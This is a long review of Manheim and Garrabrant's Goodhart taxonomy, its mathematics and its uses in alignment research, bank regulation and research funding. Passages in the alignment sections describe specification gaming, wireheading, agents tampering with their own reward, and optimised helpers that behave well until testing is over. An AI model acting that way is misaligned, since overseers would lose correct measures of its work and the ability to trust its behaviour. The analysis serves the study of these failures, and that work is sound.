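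In an intermediary intervention, the goal affects X, X affects the metric, and the regulator acts on X. The paper gives no example, but treating a fever would be one. An infection raises a patient's temperature, which raises the thermometer reading. If a nurse gives the patient medicine to lower the temperature, the reading will improve but the infection will remain.

Metric manipulation is the most direct of these interventions because the regulator sets the metric's value. The example is a teacher who changes students' grades, which teaches the students nothing and makes the grades useless as a measure of learning. A footnote adds that this assumes the teacher is the regulator. If the teacher changes the grades to please a school inspector who relies on them, the failure is adversarial Goodhart. Classifying a failure therefore requires knowing the goals of the people involved as well as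 how the metric changed.

"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" says that causal Goodhart, unlike the earlier kinds, requires no uncertainty and no misunderstanding of the relationships. A few paragraphs later, it attributes causal Goodhart to a wrong or missing understanding of causes or to "simple lack of foresight", and in his companion post Manheim called it "always a mistake of understanding". These statements conflict unless we distinguish the collapse of a relationship from the harm that follows. An engineer who knows exactly how windmills slow the wind will still change the wind by building them, but she can allow for the change and build fewer. Only an engineer who overlooks the change will be disappointed.

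In that post, Manheim also disagreed with Garrabrant's advice to use statistical methods to work out the causal structure before intervening. He argued that this is extremely hard to do well, even with randomised trials, unless one tests every combination of factors. His example was a campaign to kill birds because they eat crops. The birds also eat insects that eat crops, and nobody notices the mistake until the harvest.

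This led Manheim to disagree with Garrabrant about AI too, since Garrabrant had expected systems to avoid causal errors easily. Manheim expected the errors to appear once people let AI systems act freely in complicated environments, and thought tests in simple ones would not reveal them. He doubted that making a system minimise its impact would help, because the system would estimate its impact from the same faulty model. One reader replied that a well-designed AI would understand the danger and act cautiously when the risk was high. Manheim was not convinced, but when the reader questioned his claim that discovering causes is computationally intractable, he cited a paper and admitted that the subject was outside his expertise.

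### Mistakes about causes that are not causal Goodhart

A regulator who only selects may still be wrong about what causes what. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three such mistakes and say that they lead to regressional or extremal Goodhart, not causal Goodhart.

The first mistake is to ignore a shared cause. The regulator believes that the metric and the goal are directly connected, but both depend on X. The pram chain that chose towns by their ring sales could have made this mistake without harm, since ring sales predict births whether or not the managers understand why. The method would fail if they first narrowed the list to towns with equal numbers of couples planning a family. X would then be fixed, and the remaining differences in ring sales wouldn't predict births. The authors compare this to extremal Goodhart because the selection has moved into a region where the old relationship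 doesn't hold.

A regulator can also overlook an intermediary between the goal and the metric that adds noise. Suppose the goal has a variance of 4 and the regulator expects the metric to equal the goal plus noise with a variance of 1. Using the formula for regressional Goodhart, the regulator would predict a goal of 3 × 4/5, or 2.4, from a metric of 3. If the intermediary adds noise with another variance of 1, the correct prediction is 3 × 4/6, or 2.0. The goal will fall short of the regulator's prediction on average, but the effect is still regressional Goodhart.

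The last mistake is to ignore an additional cause, X, when the metric depends on the goal plus X, or the goal depends on the metric plus X. If X looks like ordinary noise, it makes regressional Goodhart worse. If X has a different distribution from the noise the regulator had assumed, the authors classify the case as model insufficiency. If X is nonlinear in some way, they classify it as a change in regime.

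These cases elaborate on Garrabrant's test, that causal Goodhart disappears when selection replaces intervention. They make clear that the category depends on what the regulator does rather than what the regulator believes. A commenter on Manheim's companion post was still "a little fuzzy" about what would count as a genuine case. Manheim replied with the example of an AI that someone asks for a glass of water. The AI knows that water can be ordinary or heavy and provides equal amounts of each, which makes the person ill months later. This is a good example of an instruction that leaves out something important, but it's not obvious which relationship between a metric and a goal the AI has broken by intervening.

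### Campbell's law as two equations

In the paper, adversarial Goodhart involves an agent, meaning another party in the same system with its own goals. The paper divides it into adversarial misalignment, where the agent acts independently and the regulator fails to guard against it, and cobra effects, where the regulator offers the agent an incentive and the agent responds badly.

In adversarial misalignment, the agent selects among states knowing that the regulator will later select by the metric. The agent can do damage by pushing the system to an extreme, adding to the noise or intervening in the system's causes. So the adversarial category describes how an agent can bring about the other three failures, rather than a fourth way for a statistical relationship to break.

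The paper's one worked case of adversarial misalignment bears the name of Campbell's law. The regulator has a goal G_R and a metric M_R, the agent has a goal G_A and a metric M_A, and the agent chooses its metric after seeing the regulator's:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A · X

An example helps explain why the agent in the second equation multiplies its goal by the regulator's noise. Suppose a pension fund wants skilled investment managers (G_R) and ranks investment funds by past returns (M_R), which are skill plus luck (X). An investment company wants the pension fund to choose funds with high fees (G_A). The company runs many funds and can tell which have been lucky. It cannot change their skill, luck or fees, but it can close some of them. For each fund, it measures how far the fee and the luck are from their averages, multiplies the two differences, and closes the funds where the product is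 low.

A high product means either a high fee with good luck or a low fee with bad luck, since two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. The company keeps both kinds, so its funds are no more expensive on average than before. The pension fund then picks the funds with the best returns, which eliminates the cheap funds because they are the unlucky ones.

We can calculate the effect if skill, luck and fees are independent and each is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. In this example, the company keeps every fund where fee times luck is at least 2, and the pension fund accepts every fund with a return of at least 3.

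| Who selects | Average skill of the funds left (G_R) | Average fee of the funds left (G_A) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| The company only | 0 | 0 |
| The pension fund only | 1.67 | 0 |
| The company, then the pension fund | 1.60 | 1.60 |

The company gains nothing from its own selection until the pension fund chooses. This is what Manheim and Garrabrant mean when they write that the agent "hijacks" the regulator's selection. The pension fund also gets slightly less skill from its choice, because the company has kept more of the funds with extreme luck, which makes returns a noisier measure of skill. The loss is small here because fees and skill are unrelated. Garrabrant's post assumed that the two parties' goals were opposed, which would make the damage greater, but the paper's model omits this assumption.

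The authors go on to claim that if X follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the correlation between G_A and M_A is zero over all the states and becomes positive among the states the regulator selects. The first half of this is not true in general. If G_A and X are independent, the covariance is

Cov(G_A, M_A) = E[G_A² · X] − E[G_A] · E[G_A · X]

= E[X] · (E[G_A²] − E[G_A]²)

= μ · Var(G_A).

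So if the agent's goal varies, the correlation is zero only when μ is zero. When G_A averages zero, the correlation is μ/√(μ² + σ²), which is 0.71 if μ equals σ. The paper also never states that G_A and X are independent, although the claim requires it.

The same formula shows why the second half is right when μ is zero. The regulator ignores G_A, so G_A and X remain independent among the selected states. But it favours high values of X, so the average of X becomes positive there, and so does the covariance. In the pension example, the average luck of the accepted funds is 1.67 when the company does nothing, and the correlation between fees and the company's metric rises from 0 to 0.96.

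The error is easy to repair by setting μ to zero. The agent's trick can work with other values, but with a positive μ, M_A would be a fairly good guide to the agent's goal from the beginning, so the example would no longer show its interesting result, that an agent can benefit from a metric that is useless on its own. The fourth version still contained the claim.

The name "Campbell model" is also questionable. "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" describes the model as a conflict over metrics without incentives, but Campbell's police departments were under pressure to solve more crimes, so by the paper's definitions they are an example of the cobra effect.

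### Two cobra effects with one equation

In a cobra effect, the regulator changes what the agent wants, usually by paying for a high score. The agent's new goal is G_A0 + M_R, where G_A0 is its old goal and M_R is the regulator's metric.

In the normal cobra effect, the agent responds by changing some factor Y that also raises the metric and that the regulator had ignored or assumed was constant. In the story, the officials count dead cobras to measure how many cobras people have removed from the wild. Y is the number of cobras that people breed at home, which was presumably close to zero before the reward, so the officials had no reason to think about it.

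In the non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects, and its selection worsens regressional Goodhart or leads to extremal Goodhart. The authors give no example. A reader in the LessWrong thread asked for one because the effect was hard to visualise, but the thread contains no answer. A plausible example is a health service that wants good surgeons and pays hospitals according to how many patients survive their operations. A hospital can raise its survival rate by accepting only patients who are already fairly healthy. This doesn't change any patient's chances or improve the surgeons, but it makes the survival rate a worse measure of how good they are.

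Equations 8 and 9, one for each kind of cobra effect, are identical. Both describe how the incentive changes the agent's goal. The two kinds differ only in what the agent does next, which the paper describes in its written definitions but not in the equations.

The same reader asked about a funder who wants practical applications from researchers in a very theoretical field. The funder prefers proposals that promise applications, so the researchers write about applications and carry on with their theory. The reader took this to be adversarial misalignment, which is reasonable if the researchers simply know how the funder chooses and act accordingly. But one could also call it a normal cobra effect, because the funder creates an incentive by paying for promises of applications, and the researchers have found an easy way to produce them. The paper doesn't explain how to decide between the two,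 and many real cases will be similar, because whenever people compete to be selected, selection is itself a reward.

### What became of the follow-ups

The authors left several questions open. In the first footnote they promised a separate paper on how their categories relate to the ideas of Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas. In another they acknowledged that an agent could produce the Campbell effect by changing causes instead of selecting, and said it was unclear whether the difference mattered. After presenting the Campbell model, they wrote that there were "clearly further dynamics worth exploring".

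The promised paper was still "forthcoming" in the February 2019 version, and no paper that fits the description seems to have appeared. The closest is Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2018), which discusses how to avoid Goodhart's and Campbell's laws when designing metrics.

Someone, evidently Manheim, commented in the LessWrong thread that an extension about adversarial situations was under way. In September's *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, Manheim (2018) judged the paper's treatment of these situations "still incomplete" and too focused on a regulator and an agent. He proposed five ways several agents can go wrong together. He hoped the list was complete and free of overlaps but wasn't sure of either.

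His preprint a month later, *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), gave simple models for most of the list. In accidental steering, agents jointly push a system somewhere that none of them intended. For example, fishing fleets in different regions may each take a catch that looks safe locally, until the total passes a threshold and the whole population collapses. The model is a sum that benefits everyone up to the threshold and harms them beyond it. Something similar happened on Amazon when two simple pricing programs reacted to each other and raised the price of a biology book to tens of millions of dollars. Coordination failure occurs when agents have compatible goals but waste resources competing, as scientists do when they spend time on grant applications instead of research.

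The other three involve an opponent and a victim. The opponent may steer the victim towards situations the victim's model handles badly, as a chess program does when it chooses openings its rival plays poorly. It may feed the victim false evidence or hide true evidence, for example by posting fake reviews or discouraging unhappy customers from writing real ones. Or it may break into the system the victim runs on and change the victim's goal directly.

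Manheim also restored some of the discussion of remedies that the earlier paper had dropped. He thought that quantilization, Garrabrant's suggestion of picking at random from the better options, could stop an agent from over-optimising or exploiting others by accident, but would not protect it from an opponent trying to exploit it.

Manheim reused the Campbell model in a paper for the journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing*, as an example of what an opponent can do. He changed the letters but kept the claim that the correlation is zero whatever the mean of X, and he described the opponent's metric as "purely parasitic". He submitted the paper on 28 February 2019, four days after the last revision of the taxonomy paper, and it appeared on 5 April. The peer-review record lists three anonymous reviewers, but the claim about the correlation remained, so peer review might not have caught the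 same mistake in the original.

*Multi Agent Overoptimization and Embedded Agent World Models* (Manheim, 2018) summarised the work for alignment researchers that November, and a reader asked how it related to existing scholarship. Only accidental steering looked new to this reader. Coordination failure resembled a large prisoner's dilemma, in which people who each act in their own interest all end up worse off. The opponent who exploits a victim's weak spots looked like a special case of the principal-agent problem in economics, where one person has to rely on another whose interests differ. The other two failures seemed to be special cases of that one. Manheim agreed that much relevant work existed and thought that tracing the connections might deserve its own paper, but he worried about how large the project would become.

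He gave his own assessment of the taxonomy paper and its follow-up in December 2019, in a reply to another reader's post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*. He wrote that the taxonomy paper had clarified some of the extremal and causal cases and had shown how much work the adversarial ones still needed. He thought the follow-up had made one key point, that failures among several agents are always single-agent failures that arise from misaligned goals or poor coordination, but had been "less successful than I hoped at cutting through the confusion".

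## 2018 and 2019: use and criticism among alignment researchers

Alignment researchers soon began using the paper. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (Worley, 2019) cited a copy consulted on 3 July 2018, less than four months after the paper went online. In October 2018, the Cambridge group Engineering Safe AI set it as reading for a session on Goodhart's law (Talks.cam, *Motivation for this group, Goodhart's Law*, 2018).

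Worley asked what researchers should assume when they are uncertain about something basic, such as whether an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human abilities, would have a mind. Worley recommended assuming that it would, even though the opposite assumption looks safer because a method that only adjusts code and behavior would work in either case. The reason was Goodhart's curse. People who adjust the code choose changes that make the system look aligned, and a system that infers human values from behavior selects the model that best fits its observations. Both rely on a proxy, so Worley expected both to diverge from what people value.

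Worley took only the term "regressional Goodharting" from the taxonomy, as another name for Goodhart's curse. Worley set the other mechanisms aside because this one seemed to be enough for the argument, but it probably isn't. If regressional Goodhart is the only problem and the errors are normally distributed, harder optimisation still gives better results, though not as good as the proxy suggests. To show that these methods will fail, Worley would need one of the other mechanisms. It is also unclear why reasoning with a mind would avoid the problem, since people would still have to judge from appearances whether it had worked.

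### The four mechanisms in "Embedded Agency"

Garrabrant and his MIRI colleague Abram Demski made fuller use of the taxonomy in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), which surveys what is missing from the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on. Someone playing a video game acts on it from outside and can in principle hold the whole game in their head. A real agent is smaller than its world, so it cannot model all of it accurately, and it may also change itself or build other agents. The full text went up on LessWrong in November 2018.

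Demski and Garrabrant discuss Goodhart's law in the survey where an agent delegates to a more intelligent successor or to its own future self. The successor needs a description of what the original agent wants, and optimisation magnifies small errors in that description. They cited the paper for the four mechanisms, but their explanations are closer to the post. They reused the post's basketball example, described causal Goodhart as a failure to raise the goal, and used none of the paper's subcategories.

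Their remedy for regressional Goodhart is a Bayes estimate, which removes the predictable disappointment by moving each score towards what one expected beforehand, as Smith and Winkler had recommended. This often doesn't change the ranking of the options, but Demski and Garrabrant gave an example where it does. The goal y is normally distributed with a mean of, say, zero and a variance of 1, and the proxy x is either y + 10 or y − 10, with equal probability. If x is 11, y is almost certainly 1, because the alternative is 21, which is practically impossible. If x is −7.5, y is almost certainly 2.5. Anyone who understands the noise will therefore prefer the second option, even though its proxy value is much lower. With two options to choose from, picking the higher x gives an average y of 0.28, while picking the higher Bayes estimate gives 0.56. The noise is equally large for every option,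 so this is an exception to Garrabrant's earlier advice to take the highest proxy value.

The correction is often too hard to calculate, and it is trustworthy only under a realizability assumption, which means that the truth must be among the possibilities the agent considered at the start. An agent that is smaller than its world usually can't guarantee this. Both problems arise in machine learning. A developer who picks a model because it fits the training data often can't compute the Bayesian estimate of how it will do on new data. Even with that estimate, the developer would have to ask whether the prior, meaning the probabilities assigned before seeing the data, reflected the world well enough.

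In principle, a Bayes estimate also handles extremal Goodhart, as long as the prior gives enough weight to what might happen at the extremes. The adviser in the earlier example has only seen trials with up to 2 units of fertiliser, and s units really increase the harvest by s − s²/20. Suppose she gives equal probability to this curve and to a straight line on which every unit adds one unit of harvest. Her expected gain is then s − s²/40, which is highest at 20 units. The expected gain there is 10, the average of 20 from the line and zero from the curve. If she had never thought of the curve, she would recommend as much fertiliser as the farmer could buy. She can hardly tell from her trials which is right, because the line and the curve are almost the same up to 2 units.

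The answer therefore depends mostly on the prior, and a powerful search makes the problem worse. It looks for proposals that score well under the prior, and a danger the prior omits does not count against any of them. Demski and Garrabrant pointed out that we couldn't trust a human's judgment of proposals heavily optimised to look good to that human. They inferred that the problem would remain even if an AI system judged values exactly as a human does.

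They also gave the guarantee behind quantilization, the technique of picking at random from the better options. Suppose the average size of the proxy's error over a distribution of options is at most c. If we pick at random from the top fraction f, the expected overestimate is at most c/f, because at worst all of the error is in that fraction. For example, an average error of 0.1 points over a thousand options adds up to 100 points. The proxy then overestimates a random pick from the top ten by at most 10 points on average, and a pick from the top hundred by at most 1. But somebody has to find a trustworthy distribution and estimate c, and choosing a smaller f may seem to improve the results until they suddenly fail. An agent that uses quantilization also has no special reason to build successors that use it.

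Causal Goodhart was the least developed part of the post, and Garrabrant had expected AI systems to avoid it easily. In the survey, he and Demski treat it as a hard problem. Their example is a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain. The only way to avoid such mistakes is to predict correctly what would happen under different actions, but nobody knows how an agent inside its world should reason about actions it doesn't take. This was one of MIRI's main open problems, and Demski and Garrabrant devoted much of their section on decision theory to explaining why it is unsolved.

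Adversarial Goodhart can affect an agent that builds a helper from scratch, even when nobody is opposing the agent, because a search through a large enough space will find options that carry out adversarial strategies of their own. Weak optimisation may not reveal these options, both because they turn up only once the search is powerful and because they have reason to behave well until testing is over.

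Demski and Garrabrant added that the mechanisms appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimisation gets stronger. They gave little argument for this order, and it seems plausible only for a system's own search. The police departments Campbell described corrupted a statistic under ordinary pressure, because the people who could manipulate it were there from the beginning.

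### Matching the mechanisms to specification problems

In *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (August 2019), Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, and Ramana Kumar tried to connect the taxonomy with a scheme that divides safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification concerns a system's objective, which the scheme describes at three levels. The ideal specification is what the designers want, the design specification is the objective they write down, and the revealed specification is the objective an observer would infer from the system's behavior.

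Krakovna and Kumar added two levels in between. The model specification is the best objective that the chosen formalism can express, and the implementation specification is the code that runs. This makes four gaps where something can go wrong. They gave no concrete example of the gap between the ideal and the model, but one would be a cleaning robot whose reward can depend only on which rooms are clean, when its owner also wants it to work quietly.

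| Gap | What goes wrong | Example | Goodhart type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal to model | The formalism cannot express the whole goal | A reward for clean rooms leaves out noise | Regressional |
| Model to design | The designers write down a flawed objective | A boat in a racing game goes in circles and hits the same reward blocks | Extremal |
| Design to implementation | The system can tamper with its objective | An agent that should deliver diamonds changes its reward function to reward rocks | Causal |
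| Implementation to revealed | The system does not behave as its code intends | A system explores in an unsafe way | None in particular |

They used the paper's subcategories to divide the extremal cases. The boat race, where following the track does not earn the highest score, is a change in regime. A reward that ignores whether the system breaks a vase is an example of model insufficiency. The intended behavior earns the highest score, but so do many careless ways of doing the same job.

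This distinction is clear, but it differs slightly from Manheim and Garrabrant's. By their definitions, the boat race could also be model insufficiency, because hitting reward blocks only approximated racing well.

In the causal cases, the goal affects the proxy, but the agent acts on something else that also affects the proxy, such as the reward function, the human feedback it learns from or its own observations. Krakovna and Kumar also used the mapping to group remedies. They listed ways to make the agent take the proxy less literally for flawed objectives, including quantilization and penalties for large side effects, and ways to remove the incentive to interfere for tampering. These lists restored some of the advice that the paper had cut.

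Krakovna and Kumar weren't sure that the model specification separates regressional from extremal Goodhart, because a poor formalism can be wrong in systematic ways, and strong optimisation may then do more harm than noise would. They also had trouble placing adversarial Goodhart, because an adversary can exploit any difference between proxy and goal, whichever gap it comes from. In a later review of the post, Krakovna still endorsed the mapping, but took the lack of discussion as a sign that connecting such schemes was "less valuable than I thought".

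### Objections and Manheim's reply

In 2019, the LessWrong user grue_slinky posted a list of half-baked ideas and asked readers to vote on which to develop. One was a post about three problems with the taxonomy: "adversarial" seemed too broad to be useful, "regressional" did not seem to be what Goodhart was talking about, and the adversarial category was about agents while the others were about statistics. But grue_slinky could not think of a better classification, and counted this slightly in the taxonomy's favor.

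In the full post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, grue_slinky withdrew the complaint about mixing agents with statistics. Defining categories in different terms makes it hard to show that they are complete and don't overlap, but grue_slinky had come to doubt that any single formalism would fit everything. Others kept looking for one. In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* (2025), Mateusz wrote up a colleague's ideas for a comprehensive new classification of the causes.

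grue_slinky now thought the adversarial category was worth having but needed dividing. The proposed divisions are different ways that someone who delegates a task can get the incentives wrong. One mistake is to aim at the right outcome but create bad incentives along the way. Suppose people pay 10% tax on their whole income if they earn up to £50,000, and 15% on their whole income if they earn more. Someone earning £50,000 keeps £45,000, but a raise to £52,000 would leave them with £44,200. Another mistake is to rely on information that the agent can falsify, as when executives at the American mortgage company Fannie Mae got bonuses for reporting higher earnings and inflated their earnings statements.

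The objection to regressional Goodhart survived. If taller players are better on average at every height, then height is as good a guide among very tall players as among the rest. This differs from Strathern's version of the law, in which a measure stops being good, and from Goodhart's, in which a regularity collapses. Here an imperfect measure just gives imperfect results, which grue_slinky thought was obvious to anyone. The post therefore favors a definition that covers only failures beyond the error that comes with any imperfect correlation, though it allows that regressional Goodhart might be worth a name if it means that this error is larger than people naively expect.

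One could reply that selection does weaken the correlation, as it did among the drivers who passed the licensing test, and that this fits the paper's definition of a Goodhart effect. grue_slinky mentioned this point in passing but doubted that Garrabrant had it in mind. It isn't a strong reply, because each extra point on the driving test still predicts an extra half point of skill, as it did before selection. The correlation is lower because the passing scores vary less, and it would be equally low if a researcher studied only those drivers.

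grue_slinky seems to be right that nothing has broken in regressional Goodhart. Nobody was really claiming that the category matches what Goodhart discussed, and Manheim and Garrabrant had conceded in a footnote that their categories do not. The better argument for keeping regressional Goodhart is practical. When results fall short of what a proxy led people to expect, they should check whether noise explains the shortfall before looking for a more serious cause.

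Manheim replied to *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* mostly by listing his own work, in which he said he had either admitted or addressed the points. The reply answers the complaint about breadth fairly well, since his paper on multiparty dynamics had already subdivided the adversarial cases. He added that not all of these cases are problems of delegation. Some are tragedies of the commons, where many people overuse a shared resource, and in others one agent directly corrupts another.

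His reply hardly deals with regressional Goodhart and doesn't explain why ordinary noise should count as a variant of Goodhart's law. He wrote that the taxonomy paper had made the connection with Lewis's point about tails clearer, and that his recent posts on optimisation might clarify how regressional and extremal Goodhart differ.

Part of the reply bears on a complaint grue_slinky had already withdrawn, that the definitions were not all of the same kind. If Manheim was right that failures among several agents are really single-agent failures, then "adversarial" identifies who set off a failure and the other three categories describe how it happened, so the definitions would not need to be of the same kind. Krakovna and Kumar had come close to this view when they noticed that an adversary can take advantage of any of the other three.

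### How hard it is to apply the labels

grue_slinky also suggested that someone take a large number of known examples and sort them into the taxonomy. Ben Pace had already tried to apply it to a single proxy in July 2018, when he posted on LessWrong about people who treat agreement as a sign of good reasoning. He described the difficulties in a comment, *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy*.

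A person who looks for whoever agrees with them most will tend to find people who misunderstood the question or studied the same subject, which is regressional Goodhart. If others notice that agreement is rewarded, yes-men will appear, which is adversarial Goodhart. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone thinks that agreement produces good reasoning and dismisses any discussion that ends without it. Pace found the causal category the most useful of the four, although Garrabrant had struggled to think of plausible examples for it. Pace found the extremal category the least useful because it led to advice like not becoming the dictator of a small country.

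Pace had the most trouble classifying an example about power. People agree more with their boss, so a well-meaning manager who judges his own reasoning by how often others agree with it will learn to seek more power. Pace first called this adversarial Goodhart, then causal, then regressional, then adversarial again, and asked whether anyone wanted to argue that it was extremal.

Under Garrabrant's definitions, the manager's case seems closer to causal Goodhart if people would defer to a boss whether or not he cared about agreement. The manager raises the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal, much like an agent that tampers with its reward. If people agree with him because they know he promotes those who do, the case is adversarial. Many offices probably have both problems.

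Pace also suspected that regressional and extremal Goodhart were the same error, differing greatly in size. Overrating people who share your background is regressional, and taken to its limit, that bias would lead you to prefer an identical copy of yourself. He separated the two by asking whether a case fell within the normal range of human experience, and admitted that this test depends on facts about humans rather than on mathematics.

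A reader suggested another test, which classed a problem as regressional if the proxy stops working as soon as somebody optimises it and extremal if the proxy works for a while first. The reader's example of immediate failure was an empty inbox, which is a decent sign that a person has dealt with their email until they set up a filter that deletes everything. But this is causal Goodhart by Garrabrant's definition, because the filter empties the inbox without dealing with any of the messages. The reader also thought that a proxy could not have both problems, whereas Garrabrant had said that regressional Goodhart is always present.

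The people who knew the taxonomy best also disagreed, most clearly over how to classify wireheading, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal instead of earning the reward as intended. Krakovna and Kumar classed it as tampering and therefore as causal Goodhart. grue_slinky suggested defining it as a form of adversarial Goodhart in which deceiving the person in charge is easier than achieving the goal. Demski and Garrabrant saw a case for extremal Goodhart, since only unusually high-scoring actions interfere with the reward signal. They also saw a case for causal Goodhart, and left open whether wireheading might be a fifth type or something else.

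The paper's subcategories seem to have been no easier to apply. A request in *New Paper Expanding on the Goodhart Taxonomy* for an example of a non-causal cobra effect went unanswered. Disagreements like these matter when the labels imply different remedies. Someone who considers wireheading extremal will want the system to optimise less, while someone who considers it causal will want to remove the system's access to the reward signal or its reason to interfere with it. Either remedy might help, so in such cases asking which mechanisms are involved is probably more useful than choosing a single label.

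## From 2019: use in regulation and the study of metrics

By 2019, people who study banks, scientific publishing and AI ethics were also citing the taxonomy paper. They mostly cited it for the general point that people can over-optimize a metric, and made little use of its four categories. But in several of their examples, the right remedy depends on which mechanism is involved.

### Banks that estimate their own risks

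Gai, Kemp and colleagues (2019) wrote *Regulatory complexity and the quest for robust regulation* for the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole. They argued that overly complex financial rules can add to those threats. Such rules may make regulators feel in control while giving banks more ways to game the rules or move risky business to firms they don't cover. In a footnote to this point, they wrote that the pitfalls of complex regulation "can also be related to the mechanisms behind Goodhart’s Law" and cited Manheim and Garrabrant. They named no mechanism there, and their argument doesn't depend on the footnote.

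One of their main examples is bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Under the first international rules, a bank needed €8 of capital for every €100 it lent to a company, so a risky loan needed no more capital than a safe one. In 2006, regulators began to let banks, with supervisors' approval, use their own models to estimate each loan's risk. The estimates seem to have lowered capital requirements significantly, and banks' models produced very different results for the same hypothetical loans. Gai and colleagues also cite a study of German banks, in which loans that banks assessed with their own models needed less capital than other loans but were more likely to default.

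This could happen in at least two ways. Suppose a bank's loans really need €8 of capital per €100, and the bank tries ten models that are each right on average but have a random error with a standard deviation of €1. If it adopts the model that gives the lowest requirement, that requirement will average about €6.50. The bank has responded to an incentive only by selecting a model, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a non-causal cobra effect. The bank could also look for borrowers whose risk its model underestimates and lend more to them. That would be a normal cobra effect, because the bank changes the loans themselves.

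A supervisor who suspects that the bank has picked the most lenient model could add €1.50 to the requirement. This would not stop the bank from seeking out underrated borrowers, because their loans would still need less capital than other loans with the same risk. The German evidence suggests that some banks were seeking out such borrowers, since a lenient model would explain the low requirements but not why the loans were more likely to default.

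International regulators later agreed that when a bank uses its own models, its capital requirement must be at least 72.5% of the standard requirement, or €5.80 if the standard requirement is €8. This floor limits how much a bank can gain by either method, but the requirement for the bank that chose the most lenient of ten models would usually be above it. The regulators also added a leverage ratio, a minimum level of capital that doesn't depend on risk.

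Gai and colleagues did not want simple rules everywhere. A leverage ratio requires as much capital for safe business as for risky business, so banks may cut back on the safe kind. The Volcker Rule, an American ban on speculating with customers' deposits, began as a simple idea, yet banks devised trading strategies that met its numerical tests and defeated its purpose. Gai and colleagues preferred robust rules, which keep working when something unforeseen happens, and warned that an "over-fitted" system might not cope with unknown dangers. Such a failure is close to extremal Goodhart if the rules push banks into unfamiliar conditions. Closer policing wouldn't help then, because the rules could fail even if every bank followed them in good faith.

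### Why small studies pay

Braganza (2020), in *A simple model suggesting economically rational sample-size choice drives irreproducibility*, tried to explain why scientists keep running studies that are too small to be reliable, despite calls for improvement since at least 1962. Braganza (2019) had posted a first version as a preprint that August. In his model, scientists receive grant money only when they publish, and they can publish only positive findings, meaning statistically significant effects. Each study compares two groups of *s* subjects, and its expected profit is

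Profit = F × [0.05 × (1 − b) + P × b] − s.

Here F is the grant income from one publication, measured as the number of pairs of subjects it would pay for, and b is the share of hypotheses that are true. P is the study's power, its chance of detecting an effect that exists, and 0.05 is its chance of finding an effect when there is none. A larger study has more power but costs more.

Suppose F is 200, one hypothesis in five is true, and a real effect is half a standard deviation in size. A study with 64 subjects per group has 80% power, the usual standard. It earns 200 × (0.04 + 0.16) = 40 on average and costs 64, so the scientist loses 24. With 4 subjects per group, the power is only about 9%, but the study earns about 12 and costs 4, for a profit of 8. Most of this income comes from false positives, since only about 31% of the small study's positive findings would be true, compared with 80%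 of the large study's. If half of all hypotheses were true, the most profitable study would have about 45 subjects per group.

Braganza cited the taxonomy paper once, as one of five references for the claim that competition based on a proxy can corrupt a system. He didn't use its categories, but they can be applied to his model. He thought that scientists might work out which sample size is rewarded most, or that those who happened to run small studies might win more funding and so survive. If scientists are responding to the incentive, this is a cobra effect. If they aren't, and funders keep choosing whoever publishes most, the funders have overlooked that small samples also raise the number of publications. Manheim and Garrabrant would class that mistake as regressional or extremal Goodhart.

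*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) discusses an earlier model of this kind of selection. In that model, research methods get worse because the methods that produce more publications spread, even though no scientist changes methods in response to incentives. Other explanations of Goodhart's law do not cover this case. For example, *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* (2022), an article on EU law and recommender systems, attributes the effect only to people changing their behavior in response to a measure.

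Appealing to scientists' integrity might work on those who deliberately run small studies to publish more. But where grants go to the laboratories that publish most, a laboratory that heeded the appeal would publish less and might lose its funding. In Braganza's 2022 simulation, which combined individual choice with selection, people's commitment to the shared goal could hold back the pressure, but competition could also limit how far they acted on that commitment.

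The remedy he tested in the sample-size model should help in both cases because it changes which results scientists can publish. When a study finds no significant effect, the scientist tests whether the effect is reliably smaller than a size chosen beforehand and, if it is, can publish a negative finding. Small studies seldom pass this test, so larger ones become more profitable. In the simulations Braganza considered more realistic, between 26% and 40% of positive findings were true under the usual rules. When scientists could also publish any effect reliably smaller than the one they had expected, the figure was at least 90%, except where publications brought in little money.

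Generative AI may weaken publication counts as a measure of scholarship in another way. Universities treat a scholar's output as a sign of originality and rigour, and *Algorithmic scholarship and academic evaluation* (2026) describes how AI makes drafting and summarising faster. If scholars use AI only for convenience, the counts will become less informative even though nobody is optimising them. By the standard Garrabrant set in the argument about sugar, that isn't a Goodhart effect, and rewarding publications less wouldn't fix it. If scholars use AI to write more papers because universities reward publications, smaller rewards should help.

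### Stroke records and hospital waiting times

Thomas (2019) argued in her blog post *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* that AI magnifies the harm metrics can do because most AI systems work by optimising metrics. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) expanded the post with more academic background and some remedies. Thomas and Uminsky (2022) published a version in the journal *Patterns*.

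They summarised all four types in a few lines of their related work section. Their version of causal Goodhart, in which intervening on one quantity may not affect the other, is closer to Garrabrant's post than to the paper. They mentioned that the paper subdivides the causal and adversarial categories, but not that it also subdivides the extremal one.

After this summary, Thomas and Uminsky didn't use the categories again. They grouped their cases under four headings of their own: metrics are only proxies, people will game metrics, metrics favor the short term, and many online metrics come from addictive environments.

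Under the heading about proxies, they discuss researchers who looked for signs in medical records that a patient would later have a stroke. Some of the best predictors, such as an accidental injury or a colonoscopy, made no medical sense. The records showed who had gone to a doctor, received the necessary tests and been given the billing code for a stroke, rather than who had suffered one. The model was largely identifying people who used a lot of health care.

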